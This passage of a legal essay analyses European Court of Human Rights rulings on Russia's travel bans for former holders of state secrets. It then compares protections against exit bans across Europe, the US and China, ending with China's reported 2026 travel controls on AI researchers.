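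The comparison helps the Russian applicants only up to a point, because a secrecy clause follows from the work itself, whereas union membership had nothing to do with Sørensen's ability to do his job. In another respect their case is stronger than his. Sørensen could escape the union by leaving his job, but the travel ban continued after the Russians left theirs, and some of them had been freer to travel before they resigned.

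The other comparison was *Eweida and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2013), about four Christians in conflict with their employers. In older cases the Commission had held that an employer did not interfere with religious freedom if the worker could resign. In *Eweida*, the Court preferred to weigh the possibility of changing jobs when deciding whether a restriction was proportionate. The legal blog Strasbourg Observers (2013) welcomed this, writing that the question had always belonged in the proportionality assessment.

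Nadia Eweida, one of the four applicants, won against British Airways, which had sent her home for wearing a visible cross, because the airline's wish to project a certain image was a weak reason. Gary McFarlane, a relationship counsellor and another of the four, lost. He had enrolled in training in sexual counselling knowing his employer would not let him turn away same-sex couples. The Court said his choice was not decisive but counted in the balance, and gave more weight to the employer's aim of serving everyone without discrimination. The case the judges cited against Russia therefore also shows that a worker's consent can count against him when the employer has a good reason for its rule.

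### The pay rise

The military court that rejected Soltysyak's complaint in 2005 mentioned his pay rise as well as his consent. He told the Strasbourg judges that 20 per cent more pay was not enough for five years in which he could not visit his closest relatives. They did not respond to this in 2011, but in *Berkovich* they accepted the applicants' account that the extra money rewarded them for the responsibility of handling secrets and stopped when they left, so they received nothing while the ban was in force.

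The way the bonus was calculated suggests that it was not meant as compensation for the travel ban. It was paid for each month a man served, but the ban could last five years however long he had served. At Soltysyak's rate, Garkusha's twenty-seven months in the FSB would have earned him about five and a half months' extra pay, while a colleague who served twenty years would have earned four years' extra pay for a ban of the same length. The timing of the payments is weaker evidence, since an employer can pay in advance for a later burden and the worker can save the money.

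### Consent to a ban that does not work

The Court also gave an answer that did not depend on the form of the contracts or the pay. It had already found that the ban did not protect secrets, and in *Soltysyak* (§ 53) it held that the applicant's signature did not change this. In *Berkovich* (§ 97) it added that the waiver could not "in any event" affect that finding.

Protocol No. 4 allows a state to restrict the right to leave only for one of the aims it lists, and the person's agreement is not one of them. Consent can make a restriction easier to bear, but the restriction must still serve a listed aim.

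A serious objection is that if someone has truly given up a right, the state arguably has no interference left to justify, so the usefulness of the ban should not matter. An ordinary contract can bind a person to a pointless clause, and a defendant who declines a lawyer does not have to show that this serves the public. The judges did not have to address this objection because they had found the waiver defective anyway. Their phrase "in any event" indicates how they would probably answer it, but the Court has not yet had to apply that phrase to someone who really did agree.

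A strict rule against waivers could also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. If a security service cannot rely on a promise not to travel, it may prefer to hire people with no reason to go abroad, and an officer like Boldyrev might never get a clearance. That is a reason to give consent some weight when workers have a real choice, which the men with standard contracts did not have.

### Why military status did not help

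The government first argued that the Court could not hear Soltysyak's complaint, relying on a rule that excludes some disputes between a state and its officials from the right to a fair trial. The Court answered that the rule concerned only that right, and that Protocol No. 4 protects "everyone" (§ 28). In *Berkovich* the government cited *Lazaridis v. Greece* (2016), in which the Court held that military service falls outside the ban on forced labour in Article 4 of the Convention, and asked the Court to take the same approach to travel.

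Article 4 excludes military service from its definition of forced labour, and Article 11, on assembly and association, allows special restrictions on members of the armed forces and the police. Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 has no such clause, although its drafters could refer to both older articles. Russia could have tried to limit its obligations towards soldiers by entering a reservation when it ratified the protocol, but did not.

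The text does not fully settle the matter, because the Court sometimes lets states restrict soldiers more than civilians even where an article does not mention soldiers. *Kalaç v. Turkey* (1997) concerned a military judge whom the air force had retired for his religious activities. The Court held that by choosing a military career he had accepted military discipline and the limits that come with it. This was a better precedent for Russia than *Lazaridis*. The judges in *Soltysyak* cited *Kalaç* themselves, but said that even a restriction on soldiers must be commensurate with its protective function.

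Military discipline also does little to explain this ban. It applied to men who had left the service, and the civilians Bartik and Berkovich were under the same five-year limit. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), another of the Court's precedents on soldiers, it accepted the conviction of an air force officer for disclosing military information. That ruling supports a duty of silence, which all the applicants still had.

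The Russian army refused Konstantin Markin the three years' parental leave that it gave to servicewomen. In his case, Russia's Constitutional Court held that a citizen who signs a military contract "voluntarily chooses a professional activity" that limits his rights, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Konstantin Markin v. Russia* (2010). The Grand Chamber later held that no contract could waive the right not to suffer sex discrimination, in a passage that Strasbourg Observers (2012) quotes. The right to leave a country does not have that absolute protection, so a soldier's signature could count in favor of a travel ban if the ban was effective at protecting secrets.

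### A one-year limit with full pay

Suppose a state laboratory wants to hire a missile engineer who has two other good offers and a lawyer negotiating her contract. She agrees not to travel abroad privately for one year after her last access to secrets, and the laboratory agrees to pay her full salary for that year, even if she finds another job. Most of what the Court said about the Russian contracts would not apply to hers.

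| The Court's answer to Russia | Does it apply to the engineer? |
|---|---|
| Workers had no influence on the terms | No. She negotiated the clause and could have gone elsewhere |
| The waiver was ambiguous | No. She knows how long the limit lasts |
| The extra pay was not compensation and ended with the job | No. The laboratory pays her for the restriction, while it lasts |
| The ban did not protect secrets | Yes, unless the state can show what it prevents |
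| A restriction must stay justified as circumstances change | Yes |

The fourth answer would be enough for her to win if the state defended the limit as badly as Russia defended its ban, because she can send what she knows from home whatever her salary. But if the state could show that the limit prevented some leaks, the judges would have to weigh that gain against the burden on her, and her consent would make the burden much lighter. Her case would then be closer to McFarlane than to Sørensen. A negotiated limit therefore has its best chance where the evidence for a ban is good but not overwhelming.

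A worker might sign at thirty, leave at forty and learn a month later that her brother abroad is dying, so the laboratory would need a quick way to make exceptions. It is less clear whether she could withdraw her consent altogether. A suspect who has waived the right to a lawyer can undo the waiver by explicitly asking for one. If the same applied to travel, her promise would stop binding her as soon as she asked for her passport, and the state would have paid her for nothing. The Court might well avoid that result because she, unlike a suspect, accepted a salary in exchange.

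How the state enforces a worker's promise not to travel abroad may matter more than the promise itself. If she flies abroad anyway, the laboratory can stop her salary and claim back what it has paid. Holding her passport is a much harsher measure, and a state that had the financial remedy would have to explain why it was not enough. It might be able to do so if a foreign weapons programme had offered to cover her losses.

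If a private company had hired her and could only sue for the money, no authority would stop her at the border, so she would have to argue that the state had failed to protect her from the contract. The Grand Chamber decided *Sørensen* on that basis because Danish law allowed the union agreements, but the Court has taken this approach to freedom of movement in very few cases.

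## The practice of other European states and Russia's failure to comply

By 2011 no other member of the Council of Europe still stopped people who had held state secrets from travelling abroad for private reasons. The Court compared Russia with the other members in all three judgments. From *Soltysyak* onwards it used the comparison to demand a better justification than it usually expects from a government defending national security.

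### What a European consensus does

The Court often looks at how other member states handle the same problem, because phrases such as "necessary in a democratic society" do not specify how far a state may go. A restriction is harder to justify as necessary if nearly all of them manage without it. Lawyers call such a common practice a European consensus.

In *Soltysyak* (§ 51) the Court said only that a state's failure to meet a common standard "may constitute a relevant consideration" when it interprets the Convention. It cited two Grand Chamber judgments. In *Tănase v. Moldova* (2010) the Court ruled against a law that kept people with a second nationality out of parliament, partly because very few other states had such a rule. In *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008), about a union of municipal workers, it relied on international labour standards, some of which Turkey had never accepted.

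However, the Court does not automatically follow the practice of most member states. In *A, B and C v. Ireland*, decided about two months before *Soltysyak*, it let Ireland keep its ban on abortions sought for reasons of health or well-being, even though it found that most member states allowed abortion on wider grounds.

The comparison with other European states counted for more against Russia because the UN Human Rights Committee had criticised such bans in its General Comment and Russia had promised in 1996 to end its own. Russia had also ratified Protocol No. 4 without a reservation, which a state can use to exempt an existing law. The judges concluded that the government had to give "a particularly compelling justification" for keeping the ban.

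The Court did not explain what would count as a particularly compelling justification. It normally leaves national authorities some latitude in security cases, but it probably gives much less to a government that needs such a justification.

The demand for an explanation is reasonable when one state says it needs a measure that no other state uses. France and the United Kingdom also build missiles and employ spies, and the Court's survey recorded no such ban there. Russia could have tried to explain the difference, for instance by arguing that badly paid engineers in its defence industry were easier to bribe, but it did not. A weakness of the method is that it counts all states equally. A judge can learn little about the risks of missile secrets from the absence of a travel ban in Iceland or Liechtenstein, so the count of forty-six members against one is less persuasive than it looks.

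### The survey of member states

According to the survey in *Soltysyak* (§§ 21-22), the founding members of the Council of Europe had not legally restricted their citizens' private travel abroad since the organisation began in 1949. The Schengen Agreement of 1985 later removed border checks in much of western Europe, which would also make an exit ban very hard to enforce there. Many former socialist countries had inherited restrictions like Russia's and repealed them as they became democracies, including Estonia, Georgia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Azerbaijan was the last to do so, in December 2005.

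Russia was therefore not the only state with such a ban when the Baikonur police turned Soltysyak down in May 2005. The Court compared Russia with other European states as they were in 2011. The difference in dates mattered little to Soltysyak, because his ban continued for more than three years after Azerbaijan repealed its own.

Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine still placed temporary limits on permanent emigration by people who had known state secrets, while letting them travel privately. The survey in *Berkovich* (§ 61) leaves these limits out. They are easy to evade, since a person can leave for a holiday and stay abroad. Even so, the consensus against restrictions is slightly stronger for holidays and family visits than for permanent emigration.

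The survey also covers only laws. A state can stop its employees from travelling abroad by other means, such as the conditions of a security clearance, and Russia's lawyers relied on this point in *Berkovich*.

### Secret limits and limits by destination

The Russian government conceded that most member states had no explicit legal restriction, but alleged that many of them controlled people who knew secrets through "a secret system of measures" (§ 88). It gave four examples, and the Court answered three of them in § 98.

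| State | What Russia alleged | The Court's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | The law allows a ban of up to five years | Azerbaijan abolished its travel ban in 2005 |
| Belarus | The authorities set the length of each ban case by case | Belarus is not a member, and the Convention does not bind it |
| Greece | A court can order a ban, and two ministries use secret rules to refuse travel to their employees | None |
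| The Netherlands | Soldiers and intelligence officers may not visit certain countries, including Iraq, Iran and Belarus, or regions of military conflict | Limits on travel to zones of hostilities are "in no way comparable" to a ban on leaving at all |

The silence on Greece is unfortunate but probably harmless. Russia seems to have offered no proof of the secret rules, which it said applied to serving employees, and Greece has not ratified Protocol No. 4.

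The Court's answer on the Netherlands fits Iraq but not Iran or Belarus, neither of which was a battlefield in 2018. If the Dutch government did keep its officers out of Belarus, it was presumably worried about the Belarusian security service. The Court accepted that a state may need to keep people away from a war, but it did not say whether a state may keep them away from a country whose spies it fears.

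### If other states adopted such bans

If twenty member states, alarmed by espionage, passed laws like Russia's, some of the Court's reasons would weaken, but most would not.

| The Court's reason | Where | Does it depend on what other states do? |
|---|---|---|
| A person can reveal secrets without travelling | *Bartik*, § 49; *Soltysyak*, § 52; *Berkovich*, § 94 | No |
| Nobody assessed the risk in the individual case | *Soltysyak*, § 52; *Berkovich*, § 96 | No |
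| Russia let people travel while their knowledge was current | *Berkovich*, § 95 | No |
| The contracts did not amount to a waiver | *Berkovich*, § 97 | No |
| Part of Soltysyak's ban had no legal basis | *Soltysyak*, §§ 43 and 55 | No |
| Russia needed a particularly compelling justification | *Soltysyak*, § 51; *Berkovich*, § 98 | Largely |
| Russia had promised to end the ban | *Bartik*, § 50; *Soltysyak*, § 51; *Berkovich*, § 113 | Partly, because the promise left room for generally accepted restrictions |

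*Bartik* is the best evidence that Russia would have lost even without the comparison with other states' practice. The judges had already found that the ban did not protect secrets when they turned to that comparison, and they did not yet require a particularly compelling justification.

But the argument about secrets also depends partly on consensus. If twenty governments had adopted such a ban, judges would be slower to infer that it was useless. Wide adoption would not have saved a ban that officials applied without considering the individual, but it could help a government whose officials reviewed each case and had some evidence of danger.

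It is unclear whether a new consensus among European states can reduce the Convention's protection. The Court treats the Convention as a "living instrument" and has mostly used changes in European practice to extend rights. If states could widen their powers just by acting together, the Convention would protect people least when most governments wanted to restrict their rights. But if common practice counts only when it favours the applicant, it is a poor guide to what a democratic society needs.

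### Latvia's ban on travel to Russia and Belarus

Latvia, which the Court had listed among the states that repealed their old restrictions, has since adopted a new one. On 12 June 2025 its parliament, the Saeima, passed a law that forbids certain people to travel to Russia and Belarus. According to the Saeima's *Travel to Russia and Belarus prohibited for certain public officials* (2025), the law covers holders of permits for access to state secrets, people responsible for the security of critical infrastructure, staff of the defence, interior and justice ministries, and members of parliament. The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports in principle bill banning part of public administration employees*, which covers the bill at an earlier stage, also lists diplomats, judges and prosecutors.

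Latvia's reasons for its travel ban resemble those Russia gave in Strasbourg. Supporters of the law argued that Russia and Belarus were increasing their spying, that any Latvian who crossed the border was of interest to them, and that Latvia could do little to protect its citizens there. The ban covers transit and allows exceptions only for official duties or humanitarian reasons, according to UNITED24 Media's *Latvia bans officials from traveling to Russia and Belarus*.

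The Latvian ban would still be much easier to defend than the Russian one. It bans travel to only two countries. It applies to people who currently hold a permit, when their knowledge is fresh, so the Court's complaint about Russia's inconsistency does not apply. The danger is also less speculative, because Russian security officers can detain a visitor in Russia but not in Riga.

The Court might object that the ban is categorical, since it applies without proof that a particular official is at risk and covers many people who may know no secrets. About a quarter of Latvia's inhabitants are ethnic Russians, so the restriction will separate some officials from close relatives. An officer in Riga whose mother is dying in Pskov would be in Boldyrev's position with the countries reversed, and his case would depend on whether the humanitarian exception worked in practice.

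The remark in *Berkovich* about zones of hostilities gives Latvia only partial support. Russia was at war with Ukraine when Latvia passed the law, but most of Russia was far from the fighting, and Belarus was not a battlefield. A government defending such a law would do better to rely on evidence of recruitment and arrests. One law does not establish a European consensus, and even if many states copied it, they would be restricting travel only to certain countries, so Russia's ban on all foreign travel would still be an exception.

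### The promise of 1996

Before joining the Council of Europe, Russia undertook to stop restricting, "with immediate effect", the travel of people who knew state secrets, except for restrictions "generally accepted in Council of Europe member states". The Council's Parliamentary Assembly listed this among Russia's intentions as a member in its opinion of 25 January 1996 on the Russian application. Russia joined on 28 February, and on 15 August it enacted the ban again in section 15 of its new Entry and Exit Act.

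In *Berkovich* (§ 111) the government argued that an intention to end restrictions did not mean repealing all of them, and that no document set out which ones were generally accepted. The exception for generally accepted restrictions was vague, but Russia could not name any member state whose law contained a comparable ban, so on any reading the exception did not cover its own. The government, by then a member of the Council of Europe for twenty-two years, also said that it had to balance its commitments against sovereignty and security, and that it might repeal the restrictions gradually in the future.

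### Supervision without a change in the law

The Committee of Ministers asks a state what it has done to comply with a judgment and keeps the case open until the Committee is satisfied. The state may have to help the applicant, and may also have to take general measures to prevent the same violation from happening to others.

In early 2012 Russia reported that, as its first general measures, it had sent copies of the *Soltysyak* judgment to courts, ministries, prosecutors and migration officials and had published extracts in legal databases. It said further steps were "currently being considered" (*Berkovich*, § 63). Circulating the judgment could do little by itself because the statute that officials were applying had not changed.

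In 2018 the Court went further than it had in *Bartik* and *Soltysyak*. Article 46 of the Convention obliges states to abide by the judgments against them, and the judges found Russia's long failure to keep its promise to the Assembly and to carry out those two judgments "at variance" with that duty (§ 116). Because Article 46 covers only judgments, the broken promise could not itself violate it, but the failure to carry out the two judgments was enough. The Court did not order Russia to repeal section 15 and left the Committee of Ministers to decide what Russia had to do.

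The Russian Ministry of Justice replied in October 2019 with a longer list of measures. In December 2012 the Inter-agency Commission had issued guidelines telling officials to consider factors including how much the person knew, whether that information was still secret, the situation in the destination country, and humanitarian reasons such as the death of a close relative. A 2015 procedural code had moved the burden of proof in such disputes to the authorities. After *Berkovich*, the supreme court of the Komi republic had advised lower judges to look beyond the fact that a person had held a clearance.

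On paper, this met several of the Court's criticisms. The guidelines were more complete than the Constitutional Court's list, which had not mentioned the destination. But four months after they were issued, the FSB in Krasnodar barred Burnayev from travelling abroad because he had once seen a theft file. The ministry wrote that work on amending the statutes was "still ongoing".

The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers had closed *Bartik* and *Soltysyak* that July, so *Berkovich* was the only case left through which to pursue reform. It had to compete for attention with other Russian cases, and 1,797 cases against Russia were awaiting full compliance in March 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *Country Factsheet* (2021). The main issues the factsheet lists include killings and disappearances in Chechnya and torture in police custody, but not the exit ban.

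### Tighter rules and new complaints

While Russia was reporting progress, some of its agencies were tightening travel restrictions. In 2014 the prison service recommended that none of its officers travel abroad, citing the international situation after Russia's annexation of Crimea. In January 2015 the Interior Ministry restricted foreign travel for all staff with access to state secrets, civilians included. This made Russian practice more consistent, since people now faced limits during their service as well as after it, but it also restricted more people.

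Inna Tobolich, a Moscow police officer, had only the lowest clearance, "confidential". Her children lived with her mother in Moldova. After a visit in early 2017, she kept her travel passport at home instead of handing it in within five days, in case something happened to her family. In May she went again, believing that her superiors had agreed. They suspended her in June and dismissed her in July for absence without leave. The Moscow City Court found the dismissal unlawful, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in February 2019, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Tobolich v. Russia* (2020). In 2011 the Supreme Court had struck down a similar travel permit requirement for the army's civilian staff.

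The complaints that Baranov, Popov and Sedykh brought after *Berkovich* suggest Russian courts had changed little. In *Sedykh*, the retired prison officer argued that what he knew about prison management might interest local criminals but had no value to a foreign intelligence service. Two security officials testified that his five-year ban reflected the nature and relevance of the information, and the regional court accepted this. It added that his sick uncle was not a close relative and could come to Russia himself, because he also had a Russian passport. Sedykh cited *Bartik* and *Berkovich* on appeal, but the Supreme Court summarily dismissed it in July 2019.

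Unlike the courts in *Berkovich*, the court in Sedykh's case heard evidence about the information. But the evidence came from his former employer, and the judges did not ask whether keeping him in Russia would protect anything.

*Popov* shows that a person could be under a travel ban without knowing it. By the applicant's account, a Moscow police department told him in writing three times in 2017 that his right to leave was unrestricted. The same department had already signed a decision restricting it in July 2016, and it signed another in July 2017. He travelled freely until British officers took his passport in May 2018, and learned of the decisions only afterwards. His last contract did not mention a travel restriction.

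The Court notified Russia of all four complaints in 2020. These should have been easy cases after *Berkovich*, but the Court does not seem to have delivered a judgment in any of them.

### After Russia left the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September. The European Court of Human Rights still decides complaints about events before that date. It could therefore rule on all but the last ten months of Sedykh's ban, which ran until July 2023.

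In 2025 the Court still delivered 156 judgments on Russia and found at least one violation in 153 of them (European Court of Human Rights, 2026). The Committee of Ministers still supervises the Russian judgments, according to PILA's *ECtHR rules Russia violated freedom of expression and freedom of assembly rights* (2025). But in June 2022 Russia passed a law under which it does not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March that year, so a new ruling on exit bans would have little practical effect there.

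The Council of Europe's *Main Achievements in Member States* lists sixty-three human rights problems that the Committee considered resolved in Russia before its expulsion. The only one under Article 2 of Protocol No. 4 concerns residence registration. The travel ban on former holders of state secrets is not listed because Russia never repealed it.

Russia has since made the ban easier to enforce. A government decree in force since December 2023 requires Russians barred from leaving the country, including those barred because of their access to state secrets, to hand in their travel passports within five days of learning of the restriction. They can still go to the Russian courts. They can also complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, since Russia remains a party to the Covenant, but the Committee's findings, unlike the Court's judgments, are not binding.

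## Where the right applies, and China's travel controls on AI researchers

Russians lost the protection of these rulings when Russia left the Council of Europe. Most of the people who build the most capable AI systems never had it, because the leading companies are in the United States and China, which do not belong to the Council. Google DeepMind, the best-known European laboratory, is in London, and the United Kingdom has not ratified Protocol No. 4.

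| Place | Treaty record | What a researcher there could mainly rely on |
|---|---|---|
| France | Ratified Protocol No. 4 on 3 May 1974 | The rulings themselves |
| Germany | Ratified Protocol No. 4 on 1 June 1968 | The rulings themselves |
| United Kingdom | Signed Protocol No. 4 on 16 September 1963, has not ratified it | Article 8 of the Convention |
| Switzerland | Has neither signed nor ratified Protocol No. 4 | Article 8 of the Convention |
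| United States | Ratified the Covenant on 8 June 1992 | The US Constitution |
| China | Signed the Covenant on 5 October 1998, has not ratified it | Chinese law |

The European entries follow Overheid.nl's *Protocol No. 4 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty. UK Parliament's *Protocol No. 4 to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* also shows that Britain has signed the protocol but not ratified it. The American date comes from *US Ratification of International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, and the Chinese date comes from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Signing of the International Convention on Civil and Political Rights*.

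In France and Germany the protocol protects everyone, so an American at a Paris laboratory could use it to challenge a French exit ban. But it binds only states that have ratified it. If a Chinese engineer from the same laboratory visited China and the authorities stopped her from leaving, she could not bring a case against China in Strasbourg.

Britain signed the protocol on the day it opened but has not ratified it. In 1985 Baroness Young, a Foreign Office minister, told the House of Lords that the government was still considering ratification because some provisions might conflict with British law. In UK Parliament's record of the exchange, she also lists seven other members that had not ratified. Cyprus, Malta, Liechtenstein and Spain have since done so. The most likely obstacle for Britain is Article 3, which forbids a state to refuse entry to its own nationals, because Britain has several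 classes of overseas nationals with no right to live there. Article 3 does not concern exit bans, but without ratification researchers in London lack the protocol's right to leave, which researchers in Paris have.

### Article 8 as a substitute

The rest of the Convention still binds Britain and Switzerland, including Article 8 on private and family life. The Court has used Article 8 against travel bans in states that have not ratified the protocol. In *İletmiş v. Turkey* (2005), Turkey had taken the passport of a Turkish man who had lived in Germany for many years, and kept it for about seven years while it prosecuted him, though he was eventually acquitted. The Court found a violation of Article 8 and treated Turkey's failure to ratify the protocol as irrelevant. It reasoned that freedom to cross borders is essential to private life, especially for someone with family, work and economic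 ties in several countries.

The same kind of claim has also succeeded against Switzerland. Youssef Nada lived in an Italian enclave of about 1.6 square kilometres inside Switzerland. For six years Switzerland, applying a United Nations sanctions list, barred him from crossing its territory, so he could not reach the rest of Italy. In *Nada v. Switzerland* (2012) the Court found a violation of Article 8 because the ban made it hard for him to see friends and relatives and to get medical care.

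Many AI researchers fit the description in *İletmiş* because they work in one country and have parents in another. A British engineer who has no ties abroad and wants to spend two weeks in Spain would have a weaker claim. Even family ties do not guarantee success, since the Court rejected Bartik's Article 8 complaint about his father.

Article 8's list of permitted aims includes the "economic well-being of the country", which is very close to the phrase that the experts struck out of Protocol No. 4. A British government could therefore defend an exit ban by arguing that losing AI researchers would harm the economy, an argument not open to a French government. The British government would still have to show that the ban was necessary in a democratic society.

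Britain might also object that the Court should not use Article 8 to apply a protocol that Britain chose not to ratify. It has had some success with this kind of argument under Article 5, the right to liberty. In *Austin and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2012), about a police cordon around a demonstration, the Court said that Article 5 should not in principle be read as imposing the protocol's requirements on states that have not ratified it. But *İletmiş* makes the objection much harder to raise under Article 8.

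### EU free-movement law

Citizens of the European Union have a separate right under Directive 2004/38 to leave their own country for another member state. Article 27 allows a government to restrict this right for reasons of public policy, public security or public health, but not to serve economic ends. A restriction must be proportionate and based only on the individual's personal conduct, which must pose a genuine, present and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. A government cannot justify a restriction on grounds of general prevention.

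The EU's Court of Justice applied this to an exit ban in *Jipa* (2008). Belgium had sent Gheorghe Jipa back to Romania for staying there illegally, and a Romanian ministry asked a court to bar him from travelling to Belgium for up to three years. The judges held that Romania could do this only if Jipa's own conduct posed such a threat, and that Belgium's decision to send him home did not prove that it did.

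Russia's ban would have failed this test, because knowing a secret is not conduct. EU law is clearer on this point than the Strasbourg cases, which leave open whether a state may ban someone from travelling because of what he knows if it has good evidence of danger.

The EU protection is also narrower in that it covers only EU citizens and, to some extent, their families, so it does little for an American or an Indian working in Paris. It also applies only to travel within the EU. Germany could take an engineer's passport and leave him his identity card, and he could then fly to Dublin but not to Boston. To challenge that, he would have to rely on Protocol No. 4, under which a person who can reach only neighbouring countries still counts as restricted. British citizens lost the EU protection when the UK left the EU.

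### Suspending the right in an emergency

A government that wanted to keep its researchers at home could try to suspend the right. Article 15 of the Convention allows this in war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", and the state must notify the Council of Europe. Ukraine suspended the right after Russia's 2022 invasion, when it barred most men of military age from leaving.

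When a government suspends the right, the suspension covers only measures with a sufficiently strong link to its purpose. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, the Court said this in *Domenjoud v. France* (2024), which concerned people whom the French authorities had confined to their municipalities, with a night curfew, during a state of emergency. A country at war might well be able to defend limits on its weapons researchers, but one that was only losing a technological race could hardly claim that the life of the nation was at stake.

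### The United States and *Haig v. Agee*

The Covenant binds the United States, but the Senate ratified it on the understanding that American courts could not enforce its main articles without further legislation. The United States has also not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee. An American under an exit ban would therefore have to rely on the Constitution.

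In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958) the US Supreme Court held that the right to travel is part of the liberty protected by the Fifth Amendment. Six years later, in *Aptheker v. Secretary of State*, it struck down a law that made it a crime for members of Communist organisations to apply for a passport. The law applied regardless of how active the member was, why he wanted to travel or where he was going. The Strasbourg judges made much the same objection to Russia's ban half a century later.

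In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to two, the revocation of a former CIA officer's passport. Philip Agee had announced a campaign to expose the agency's officers and had named many of them. The State Department revoked his passport in 1979, while he was living in West Germany. The Court held that the freedom to travel abroad is subordinate to national security and foreign policy.

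Agee could have published names from New York as easily as from Hamburg, so the reasoning in *Bartik* might have helped him. The American judges conceded that restricting his travel might not prevent all the harm, but thought it was enough that the government had no other way to limit it. A partly effective ban can therefore survive in the United States, but the Strasbourg cases leave doubt about whether one could survive under the European Convention.

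The ruling in *Haig v. Agee* does not support banning people from travel merely because of what they know, since the government acted on what Agee had done and said he would do. The current passport regulations still refer to a person's activities abroad and the serious damage they are causing or are likely to cause. A law that kept every former employee of an AI company in the country would look more like the one struck down in *Aptheker*, although the Supreme Court has since become more deferential to the government on foreign travel.

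### What China has agreed to

China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind it. China had joined six other UN human rights treaties by 2014, according to Human Rights in China's *UN Treaty Bodies and China*, and three of these mention the right to leave. Two of the three, the conventions on racial discrimination and on the rights of people with disabilities, mainly require states to grant the right equally.

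The Convention on the Rights of the Child goes further. When a child's parents live in different countries, Article 10 protects the right of the child and the parents to leave any country. A state may restrict that right only by law and only as far as necessary for national security or a few other aims. If an engineer in Hangzhou had a husband working in Canada, China would have to meet something close to the Strasbourg judges' test to stop their child from leaving. The family could not enforce this, because China has not accepted the complaints procedure under that treaty either.

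### Pre-approval, as reported

Outsiders know about China's pre-approval system mainly through anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government bodies had begun to require some people in advanced AI work to get approval before travelling abroad. The rule applied to people at private companies, among them Alibaba and DeepSeek, whom the authorities considered strategically important, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026).

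China had long held the passports of academics, public employees and executives at state-owned companies. In the Fortune article *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, Nusca (2026) pointed out that the focus on AI and the extension to private business were new. Those affected included startup founders, researchers and executives, but it was unclear whether officials chose them by seniority, role or another criterion.

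Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the controls had been extended to the spouses and children of some executives in AI and chipmaking, who now needed approval even for short trips. According to a summary of the report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (黃 2026, *怕都跑去美國？*), the measures were not a total ban, it was unclear whether they covered the families of everyone under restriction, and Beijing planned to add more people over time.

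The reports agree with each other and with the older practice for state employees, so the system very probably exists, but its details are much less certain. Nobody has reported how officials decide, how long they take, whether they give reasons, or what happens to a person who goes to the airport without asking permission. It is also unknown whether the duty continues after someone changes jobs, which was the issue in the Russian cases.

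### Decree 841, as published

Separately, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Decree 841 on exit and entry. Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, dates it to 22 July 2026. The state news agency announced it on 31 July, and it took effect on 15 September.

Article 4 lists three grounds on which the authorities may stop a Chinese citizen from leaving China. The table follows Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which gives the Chinese text beside an English translation.

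| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Unlawful activities abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after the person returns |
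| Breach of export-control, technology-transfer or other rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry or another State Council department | No limit stated |

The last ground is the relevant one for AI researchers. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, stress that it requires a violation, and that the authorities may not keep people in China only because of their occupation or employer. They also write that the decree does not create a new system of exit approvals. If they are right, pre-approval for AI staff must have some other basis.

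Controls on technology transfers may be easier to violate than they seem. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage, a portable device or even a conversation could count as a transfer of controlled technology. They advise particular care when core teams relocate or employees join foreign competitors.

The Japanese trade-security body CISTEC reads the decree more broadly. Its *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) describes Article 4 as a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, not only after a breach of export-control rules. The decree's text on technology supports Song and Guan, since it refers to a citizen who violates regulations. But the practical difference is small, because the older Exit and Entry Administration Law already lets State Council departments stop anyone whose departure they think may endanger national security or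 interests, even without a violation.

The authorities could act against AI executives even before the decree. CISTEC cites reports that in March 2026 they barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving China. Manus is an AI company that began in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta for about $2 billion. In April the government demanded that Meta undo the purchase. According to Newtalk's summary, however, no evidence shows that the Manus affair directly caused the later limits on researchers and their families.

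### Beijing's reasons and the critics

The government says the decree is meant to standardise exit and entry, protect travellers' lawful rights, and safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Much of it concerns ordinary matters such as safety warnings for tourists and rules for visa agents. The official question-and-answer text, which the online broker Webull reposted in machine translation, lists two problems with people who go abroad. Some fall victim to or take part in gambling and telephone fraud, and others illegally transfer technology, endangering industrial and technical security. Illegal technology transfer is a real concern for any government with advanced industries, and Western states also control technology exports.

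The Chinese authorities do not seem to have given a public reason for pre-approval. According to Bloomberg, they want to protect Chinese technology and catch up with the United States.

Critics mainly object that the terms are vague. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that only actual cases would show outsiders how China uses the power. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University thought the rules also served to "send a message" about leaks. Both comments appear in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong's objection applies more strongly to pre-approval, which has no published terms.

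A more practical criticism is that controls may drive talent away. Nusca quotes Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. An ambitious young engineer who expects to need permission for every trip at forty has a reason to move abroad at twenty-five, before the controls apply to him.

### Pre-approval under the Court's tests

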